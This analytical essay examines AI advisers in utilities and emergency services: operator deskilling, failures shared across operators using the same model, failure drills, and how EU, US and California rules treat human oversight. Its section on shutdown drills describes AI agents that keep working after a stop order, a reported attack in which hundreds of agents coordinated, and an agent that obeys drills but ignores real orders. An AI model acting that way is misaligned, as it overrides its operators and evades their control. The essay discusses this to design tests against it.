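Bainbridge (1983), writing about factories and process plants, argued that designers automate because they consider the operator unreliable, but leave the operator whatever tasks they can't work out how to automate. Those tasks usually include watching the automatic system and taking over when it fails. Taking over requires manual skill to steady the process and cognitive skill to work out what has gone wrong. An experienced operator moves a process to a new level smoothly, with few actions, while a beginner makes it swing above and below the target. But skills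 deteriorate without use, so an expert who has spent years monitoring may control the process like a beginner. Operators also have to take over when something unusual has happened, which calls for more skill than normal operation. The most reliable systems may therefore need the most spending on training, because their operators get the least practice.

An AI that only advises prevents some of this loss of skill. Wilmington's operators still set the chlorine themselves, so they keep their manual skill, but they no longer have to estimate the dose and may get worse at it. *AI and the ironies of automation* makes a similar point about people who check the output of large language models.

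The most direct evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor searches the bowel with a camera for growths called adenomas that can become cancerous. The AI marks suspicious spots on the screen, and the doctor does everything else. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced such a system in late 2021 and then did some examinations with AI and some without, depending on the date. It compared only the examinations without AI, 795 from the three months before the introduction and 648 from the three months after.

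Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients before the introduction and in 22.4% afterwards, a drop of six percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). All 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, so inexperience does not explain the drop.

Other changes might explain the drop in detection without AI. The study compared periods before and after AI was introduced, and it did not randomly assign doctors to work with or without AI. The centres did 1,382 colonoscopies in the later period, including 734 with AI. This was 74% more than in the earlier period, and busier doctors may search less carefully. The detection rate with AI was 25.3%, also below the earlier rate without it, so either the AI helped little or something else, such as the mix of patients, had changed as well. The result is a good reason to measure unaided performance elsewhere, but it is weak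 evidence that working with AI for three months reduces experts' detections by a fifth.

When operators lose skill, an AI adviser becomes harder to remove even if it never improves. Suppose an operator catches 70% of problems alone and 80% with an AI. Two years later, she still catches 80% with it but only 60% alone. Switching it off would have lowered her catch rate by 10 percentage points at the start and would now lower it by 20. On average, she still does better than she did before the AI as long as it is available more than half the time, so the plant's managers have little reason to object to her loss of skill. But the average is misleading if outages come at bad moments, and a storm or a cyberattack can disable the AI and create extra problems on the same day.

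### Many services with the same adviser

In 2003 the warnings came from companies with their own monitoring systems. If AEP had used the same alarm program and had the same fault, nobody there would have phoned with a warning. The regional coordinator, MISO, should have provided a second check, but NERC found that it was monitoring the grid with outage data that nobody had to update in real time. Other coordinators in the region used the same data for some of their own calculations.

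Utilities that share an AI could all make the same error at once. Suppose 20 utilities rely on storm forecasts that are badly wrong on 1% of days. If each has its own model and the errors are independent, five or more utilities will be wrong on the same day about once in 2,000 years. If all 20 use the same model and the same data, they will all be wrong together on three or four days a year. Each utility suffers the same number of errors in both cases, but sharing a model makes it harder to get help, because a utility that has misjudged a storm can borrow repair crews from its neighbours only if they haven't misjudged it too.

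Real cases fall between these extremes. Separate models often learn from similar data, so their errors overlap. A shared model may behave differently at each site if each site can adjust it, as with Epic's second sepsis model. Sharing also has benefits, since a supplier that finds a fault at one hospital can correct it at all of them.

A faulty correction spreads just as widely. On 19 July 2024 an update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate, and disrupted airlines, hospitals and some US emergency call centres. Customers used the product to detect intruders, but it ran so deep in the operating system that its failure stopped the whole computer. A utility that installs an AI on its operators' workstations could lose the use of them in the same way, even if the AI has no access to any equipment.

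### RAND's simulated grid

Operators who don't share a model may also do badly together. Tapia, Colbert-Kelley and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Enhanced Decision-Making Capabilities in a Noncooperative Social Welfare Optimization Game*, a working paper from the research organisation RAND, simulated a grid on which some operators generate power and others buy it for consumers. In each round, one operator may change how much it generates or buys. Everyone's payoff falls if supply and demand don't match. The operator picks action *a* with probability:

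*P(a) = e^(T·u(a)) / Σ e^(T·u(a′))*

Here *u(a)* is the payoff from action *a*, and the sum covers every action the operator considers. A higher *T* makes the operator more likely to choose the best action, though bad choices are still possible in rare cases.

The researchers gave AI to between one and 12 operators of each kind, and ran each setting 50 times for 1,000 rounds. They tested four advantages separately. Three of them, faster decisions, fewer lost connections and a stronger preference for the best action, did not reduce performance. The fourth let operators with AI consider every possible action, while the others considered only small changes to what they were already doing.

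With a few such AI operators, the grid gradually approached its best possible performance. With more of them, it got there faster, but more runs then fell to a much worse level and stayed there. Operators without AI also made bad choices, but these were small enough for others to correct. AI operators' bad choices were rare but could be very large. As an invented example, if one in 1,000 AI decisions were a mistake too large to correct, a run of 1,000 decisions would have about a 10% chance of including such a mistake when AI operators made a tenth of the decisions, and a 63% chance when they made all of them.

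RAND's popular summary of the research reports that operators without AI struggled to make sense of unexpected moves by operators who had it. The working paper describes the operators without AI as a buffer that slowed the damage. The summary's account is a reason to give every operator AI, while the working paper's is a reason to keep some operators without it.

In the same paper, limiting every operator to small changes prevented the collapse, but the runs settled about 65 times further below the optimum than runs with only a few unrestricted AI operators. The runs that collapsed ended about 300 times further below it. Tapia and colleagues suggest that a somewhat wider limit might do better.

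These results depend heavily on the assumption that people make only small changes while an AI considers everything. The paper has not been through formal peer review, the researchers could not fully reproduce the earlier study they built on, and the simulated grid has no lines that can overload and cause a cascade. In the simulation, an AI that acts is equivalent to one whose advice the operator always follows, so an advisory-only rule would make a difference here only if operators refused the wild suggestions.

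### New York's inventory

A single utility can't easily tell whether its neighbours depend on the same AI, but a regulator can ask them all. On 17 September 2026 the New York Public Service Commission ordered the state's electric, gas and water utilities to list every use of AI in their operations within 60 days, and to disclose their AI policies. Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector* reports the order under a headline quoting the commission's concern about a "growing dependency". The commission lists several ways AI may fail, including false outputs, misconfiguration, cyberattacks and "functional brittleness", and warns of consequences for the safety and reliability of critical infrastructure.

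The order counts a system as AI if it makes predictions, recommendations or decisions, so advisory systems count. This is sensible because most of the uses described so far are advisory. Utilities use AI to predict power cuts, for example. The New York Power Authority has used it to analyse drone images of vegetation, which FirstEnergy failed to judge well from its inspection flights. RAND also recommends that regulators make power companies report their use of AI.

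A list of uses doesn't show how much a utility depends on each one, however. A utility may have 50 AI tools that it could drop tomorrow and one that it could not. The inventory would be more useful if each entry also gave the model's supplier, how long the service could run without the model, which staff would take over, and when they last did so. Knowing the suppliers would let the commission see how many utilities could fail together because they rely on the same one.

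### Testing whether a service can manage alone

The Task Force's findings about FirstEnergy's control room translate fairly directly into tests for a service that uses an AI adviser.

| What FirstEnergy lacked | A test for an AI adviser |
|---|---|
| A way to keep operators aware of whether their monitoring tools worked | Stop the alerts without notice and time how long operators take to realise |
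| Reliable communication between computer staff and operators | Report a fault to the computer staff and time how long the control room waits to hear |
| Effective tests after repairs | After every restart or update, feed in a case that must raise an alert, and check that an operator receives it |
| Backup monitoring tools | Run a shift on displays that don't use the AI or its server |
| Routine analysis of what would happen if another line failed | Have operators do this analysis themselves on a schedule |

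During the first test, a second team should watch the real alerts, so that nobody misses an actual emergency.

The plant also needs a maximum time for returning to manual operation, measured from when the AI fails rather than when staff notice. The US and Australian guidance on AI in plants calls for a way back to manual operation, but a written procedure covers only what staff do once they know of the failure. At FirstEnergy, staff took 88 minutes to notice the computer fault. The rules of the time required operators to return the grid to a secure state within 30 minutes of the first line failure at 15:05, and that period had run out before any operator reported the fault. A drill that begins with an announcement does not test whether staff would notice a failure. For chlorine, a limit of an hour might be reasonable where water takes four hours to pass through the treatment basin, but a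 call centre whose AI answers the telephone has perhaps a minute to switch to manual operation.

Staffing is the main expense in preparing for an AI failure. The Oregon dispatch centre's AI assistant was handling about 60% of the calls on its non-emergency lines. If the centre had cut its staff to match and the AI then failed, the remaining staff would have faced about two and a half times as many of those calls. The centre could keep spare staff, which would use up much of the saving, or decide in advance to protect the emergency lines and let non-emergency callers wait. The second option is cheaper, but it is defensible only if the centre has checked that its staff can handle emergencies without the AI.

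Regular shifts without the AI keep operators in practice and let the plant measure what they can still do. Running one shift in 20 this way would give up about 5% of the AI's benefit. The plant could compare the operators' unaided results with those from before the AI arrived, as the Polish researchers did, and schedule more unaided shifts if the results get worse. In medicine, working without the AI may mean worse care for real patients, so it is better to practice on recorded cases where they exist. Plant operators who write down their own dose before seeing the AI's get some of the same practice every day.

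An AI agent requires a further test, because it may keep working after being told to stop. Homeland Security Newswire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* describes a stand-down drill, in which the organisation orders an agent to stop, then checks that it has ceased all activity and can no longer reach any system. The article recommends giving agents no access until they pass, and testing them as a team. It cites the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, in which about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were meant to work separately exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 took part in the attack.

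A utility should run a shutdown drill while its AI adviser is in the middle of a task, such as searching maintenance records. Staff would then look for scheduled jobs, half-finished work orders, passwords that still work and copies of the adviser. They should rely on network logs that the adviser can't alter, not on its own report that it has stopped.

The drill combines two tests that staff should run separately. In one, they order the agent to stop but leave its access in place. In the other, they cut off its access without giving an order. An agent with aims of its own might obey every order in a drill and then ignore a real one, so passing the first test is weak evidence against that danger. Cutting off access doesn't depend on the agent's cooperation, and it works equally well if an attacker is giving the agent orders.

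## What laws and official guidance require

The main rules in Europe and the United States don't forbid AI from controlling a pump or sending an ambulance. The EU's AI Act will require human oversight of some systems, including many that only advise, but not before December 2027. In the US, whether medical device law covers a piece of software depends partly on whether a clinician can check its advice. California's legislature shelved a bill that would have required human approval before an AI acts, and most other US guidance is voluntary. A utility that keeps its AI in an advisory role therefore does so mostly by choice.

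### High-risk systems under the EU AI Act

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is binding law throughout the EU. Its heaviest duties apply to "high-risk" systems, which companies may still sell and use if they meet requirements on matters such as testing, record-keeping and human oversight. Annex III lists high-risk uses, including AI intended as a safety component in running critical digital infrastructure or road traffic, or in supplying water, gas, heating or electricity. It also lists AI that evaluates and classifies emergency calls, dispatches emergency services, sets their priority, or triages emergency patients.

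The EU had planned to apply these duties from 2 August 2026. The National Law Review reports that an amendment known as the AI Omnibus, which took effect on 27 July, postponed them. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and 2 August 2028 for AI embedded in products that EU safety law already regulates. The 2027 date applies to an AI that ranks emergency calls or protects a water supply, and the 2028 date to an AI inside an insulin pump.

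Many existing systems will have longer to comply. Mondaq's *EU AI Act News* explains that the Act will cover a system already in service only if its design changes significantly after the relevant date. However, datalawgy's *Commission´s Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems* states that systems intended for public authorities, which include those for public dispatch centres, must comply by 2 August 2030 in any event. The dates for public authorities are unclear, according to Mondaq's update, so a centre that buys dispatch software in 2027 would need legal advice on its deadline.

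### Whether an advisory system can avoid the high-risk class

Article 6(3) exempts a listed system that poses no significant risk of harm, "including by not materially influencing the outcome of decision making" (quoted in Mondaq's *Who Bears Responsibility For AI In Arbitration?*). A supplier might hope this covers any AI whose advice a person can refuse.

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) classify a system by what it is for. In the Commission's view, a person's involvement doesn't change that purpose, so a provider can't obtain the exemption from high-risk status simply by adding a human to the process. The provider has to show that the AI does something minor, such as a narrow procedural task, preparation for someone else's assessment, or improvement of work that a person has already finished. A system that profiles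 people never qualifies for the exemption. The Commission published this draft for consultation in May 2026, and even a final version would not bind the courts.

| Advisory system | Can it avoid the high-risk class? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A transcript of an emergency call for the dispatcher to read | Probably | It is preparatory, if it is separate from any software that ranks calls |
| The same transcript, passed to a cardiac arrest detector | No, on the Commission's reading | Linked modules with a high-risk purpose count as one system |
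| A ranking of waiting patients | Almost certainly not | It sets priority, and predicting a patient's health is probably profiling |
| An alarm for abnormal water pressure | Probably not | The Act's preamble gives pressure monitoring as an example of a safety component |
| Recommended chlorine doses | Unclear | It depends on whether the software is a safety component |

The chlorine case is difficult because the preamble describes safety components as parts that directly protect people or infrastructure but aren't needed for the system to function. A model that mainly saves chemicals may not fit. Read literally, the description could also exclude an AI that runs the whole plant, because the plant needs it to function, while including a passive alarm. The Act's general definition is broader and covers a component whose failure endangers health, so it would probably include the plant controller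 and perhaps the dosing model.

### What Article 14 asks of the person

Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. The person in charge must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it behaves abnormally
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output
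- stop the system safely

A separate article requires the organisation using the system to assign this job to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

Article 14's oversight requirements do not limit AI to advice. The required measures vary with the system's autonomy, which implies that some high-risk systems will act by themselves. So does the provision for a stop button, which would be of little use on software that only displays a number. For remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces from street cameras, two people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Article 14 has no such rule for water, power or ambulances. A treatment plant that runs itself, like K-water's at Hwaseong, could comply if trained staff could watch it, override it and shut it down.

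The duty on automation bias is welcome but weak. A provider could try to meet it with a warning on the screen, though warnings did little in the cell-image experiment described earlier. "Effectively" is a stronger word, and a regulator could read it as requiring evidence that operators catch mistakes. But Article 14 doesn't specify how many mistakes they must catch or how much time they must be given to check.

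### The FDA's test of independent review

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) comes closer to defining a useful review. A federal statute, the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, removed some decision-support software from the legal definition of a medical device. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (29 January 2026) explains how the agency interprets that exclusion but, unlike the statute, is not binding.

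Software is exempt from regulation as a medical device only if it meets four criteria. It must not analyse medical images or signals, it must work with medical information, and it must support a health professional's judgement without directing it. It must also let the professional independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that she doesn't rely primarily on the software. The FDA suggests explaining in plain language what data the software uses, how its developers tested it, and what is missing or unusual in the patient's record.

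In one of the guidance's examples, software recommends follow-up after a mammogram. Its developers trained it on 100,000 cases from 10 clinical sites, and the doctor has enough time to consider the advice. It is still a device because the doctor can't see which parts of the patient's record it used or which factors mattered most. The Copenhagen cardiac arrest detector would have had the same problem because it gave no reasons.

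Urgent advice also fails the review test, because the FDA thinks a professional is unlikely to have time to check it. Under the guidance, the agency doesn't intend to enforce device rules against software that predicts a patient's risk of future heart trouble from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test. But the same software becomes a regulated device if it predicts an event within 24 hours. An alarm for sepsis or stroke is also a device. The National Law Review notes that the 2026 version of the guidance dropped most of the language about urgent software automatically failing the criterion on supporting judgement, but urgency still counts against software under the criterion on independent review.

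The guidance justifies this rule by claiming that automation bias increases when people must act urgently. The experiment with pathologists only partly supported that claim. The rule is still sensible, because a doctor with no time can't review the basis for advice even if she is unbiased.

In Europe, human review doesn't take an emergency-call system out of the high-risk class, but in the US, a real opportunity for review can exempt medical software from device regulation. The FDA's test is whether the software is intended to make review possible, so software can meet it even if a doctor never reads the explanation. Device regulation also allows software to do more than advise, as in the automated insulin pumps the FDA has approved.

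### California's attempt to require approval

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 833* (2025) began with the most restrictive aim of any of these measures. When Senator Jerry McNerney introduced it in February 2025, it stated an intent to prohibit AI from making or executing plans on critical infrastructure without human oversight. A March amendment replaced this with a requirement that state agencies monitor their AI in real time and approve any plan or action before execution.

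The Senate passed the bill 37–0 in June 2025, and an Assembly committee then made it more flexible. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 833* (2025) describes amendments that would let an agency's own oversight staff decide that prior approval was "substantially disruptive". The agency would then only have to review the AI's actions periodically. Prior approval is nearly always disruptive for a system making hundreds of decisions a day, so the exception could easily have become the usual practice.

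The amendments also removed a duty to report accidents involving AI. Industry groups led by TechNet had argued that the reports would give the state confidential information that could then be stolen. Their concern was reasonable, but the deleted text, preserved in CalMatters' *SB 833* (2025), would have required each report to cover how well human oversight had worked, giving the state some of the evidence that is missing for control rooms. The proposed penalty for not reporting was at most $500 a week, so a large company might have chosen to pay it rather than report.

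The Assembly's appropriations committee then held the bill on 13 August 2026, and it did not become law. The California Assembly Committee on Appropriations' *SB 833* (2025) gave members an estimate of the total cost to state agencies, possibly tens of millions of dollars a year. The state's emergency office alone expected to need six full-time staff, at $2.6 million a year after a more expensive first year. These are the agencies' own estimates, but they are a reminder that requiring human approval also means paying for the staff to provide it.

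Even if SB 833 had passed, it would have applied only to state agencies, not to a city's water department, a county's 911 centre or a privately owned power company.

### Federal guidance in 2026

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency, is writing a profile for critical infrastructure that applies its general framework for managing AI risk. ANSI's *NIST to Develop Profile for Trustworthy AI in Critical Infrastructure* (2026) describes the profile as a set of practices for operators to consider, so it will be voluntary. In April 2026 NIST was still inviting people to help shape it.

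The examples of AI in the announcement suggest that the profile won't require AI to stay in an advisory role. They include diagnostic assistants, but also agents that respond to cyberattacks autonomously within tested limits, and autonomous robots with fail-safe controllers whose behaviour is fixed and predictable. NIST seems more interested in surrounding an AI with reliable safeguards than in limiting it to recommendations from the outset.

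CISA and allied agencies also published guidance on AI agents, "Careful adoption of agentic AI services". Snow (2026), in *CISA and Partners Release Guidance for Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services*, summarises it for WaterISAC, the water industry's security network. The agencies recommend limiting an agent's privileges, overseeing and monitoring it throughout its life, and managing its risks within an organisation's existing cybersecurity programme. The guidance has no legal force and contains no general ban on agents that act. It is consistent with the agencies' December 2025 guidance on plant equipment.

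### A bright line for generative AI

Makers of industrial control equipment have proposed a firmer rule. *AI Risks to Critical Infrastructure* (2025) is a briefing that supports research by Tim Roxey, a former chief security officer of the grid reliability body NERC. Participants from companies such as ABB, Honeywell and Schneider Electric contributed to it through a working group hosted by the International Society of Automation's cybersecurity alliance. The briefing isn't an official position of the society, and it has no legal force unless a regulator adopts it.

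The proposal's limits depend on the kind of AI and how critical the controlled system is. In the most critical systems, such as nuclear safety equipment, generative AI may guide an operator but not act, and a person called the "command broker" makes the decision. In the briefing's table, the command broker also decides at the middle level, and generative AI may take limited actions only in the least critical systems. Other kinds of machine learning may act on their own at all three levels.

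The justification is that generative AI is not deterministic, meaning that it can respond differently to the same input, while engineers can test other machine learning more completely. This distinction is useful but a poor guide to safety by itself, because a deterministic model can give the same wrong answer every time. The briefing includes a fictional example of this problem, in which a grid operator relies on a faulty machine learning forecast from the kind of AI that the proposal would trust to act alone. The operator raises the limit on a vehicle charging station, and the power line feeding it disconnects.

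Companies that sell machine learning for industrial control also benefit from a rule that permits their existing products. Still, an inspector could apply much of the rule without judging anyone's intentions, which is harder with a requirement for "effective" oversight. The briefing also acknowledges that sector regulators usually have power over plant owners but not equipment suppliers, and that many sectors have no such regulator. The EU Act avoids part of this problem by placing many of its duties on the provider.

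### One ambulance under six sets of rules

Suppose an AI ranks emergency calls by medical need and pre-selects an ambulance for each, and the ambulance leaves when a dispatcher clicks "confirm".

| Rule | Legal force and date | Position on AI control | The ambulance system |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Binding, with duties for this use from 2 December 2027 | Allowed with human oversight | High-risk despite the dispatcher's click |
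| FDA guidance | Non-binding reading of binding law, January 2026 | Allowed in authorised devices | The medical ranking is probably a device, but choosing the nearest vehicle probably isn't |
| SB 833 | None, held in committee in August 2026 | Approval first, or periodic review if approval is too disruptive | The click would probably have been enough, but a county centre wasn't covered |
| NIST profile | Voluntary and still in development in April 2026 | Examples include autonomous systems | No specific advice yet |
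| Agentic AI guidance | Voluntary, 2026 | Caution and limited privileges | If the software is an agent, restrict what it can access |
| Bright-line criteria | Industry proposal, April 2025 | No generative AI acting alone in the most critical systems | A language model would need the dispatcher, but another kind of model might not |

None of these rules would forbid the system. But it isn't purely advisory, because the software is connected to the dispatch system and the dispatcher's click only releases the software's order. If the centre removed that connection and made the dispatcher enter the vehicle herself, an intruder who controlled the AI could no longer send ambulances directly. The software would still be high-risk in the EU, though, and its medical ranking would probably still be a device in the US. A centre therefore gains little legally by withholding control from the AI, even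 though the agencies' advice on limited privileges supports doing so.

The FDA's answer also depends partly on whether the dispatcher is a health professional, which its guidance defines as someone licensed, registered or certified to provide health care. Copenhagen's nurses and paramedics would probably meet an equivalent definition, while many American call-takers would not. The distinction makes little difference here, because the decision is too urgent for the software to pass the review test.

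### What the rules leave unmeasured

A dispatcher who takes three seconds to confirm each of 200 ambulance dispatches spends 10 minutes per shift on them. If a proper check takes 30 seconds, she would need 100 minutes. Under SB 833, either check would have counted as review and approval. The FDA's test is better because it depends on whether there is time to examine the reasons for a recommendation, but it determines only how the agency regulates the software. It doesn't require a hospital to give its staff that time.

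A useful definition of review would cover at least the time available, the evidence the reviewer has apart from the AI's, and the share of planted errors the reviewer catches. The EU postponed its duties for high-risk AI systems partly to allow time for technical standards, and those standards could include such a test. Without one, a dispatch centre can formally comply while its staff approve nearly everything the AI recommends. This is close to Green's objection that oversight rules make faulty algorithms easier to adopt.

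Enforcement also depends heavily on what organisations report about their own systems. In the EU, the provider is the first to decide whether its system qualifies for the exemption. California's technology department asked 204 state bodies whether they used high-risk automated decision systems, and all 198 that replied said they did not. The state Assembly's Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection found this hard to reconcile with the growing use of AI in the agencies that manage infrastructure. The survey's definition was narrower than the EU's, but the lack of a single yes suggests that at least some bodies interpreted it in their own favour.

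The EU can fine companies up to €15 million or 3% of their worldwide turnover for breaching high-risk duties. However, each member state decides how far such fines apply to public bodies, so a public dispatch centre may face none. Providers will also have to report serious incidents, including deaths, once they establish a link to the AI or a reasonable likelihood of one. This rule works for obvious failures, such as an ambulance sent to the wrong town, but if the software ranks one feverish patient below another and the first dies while waiting, the provider may never learn that there was anything to report.
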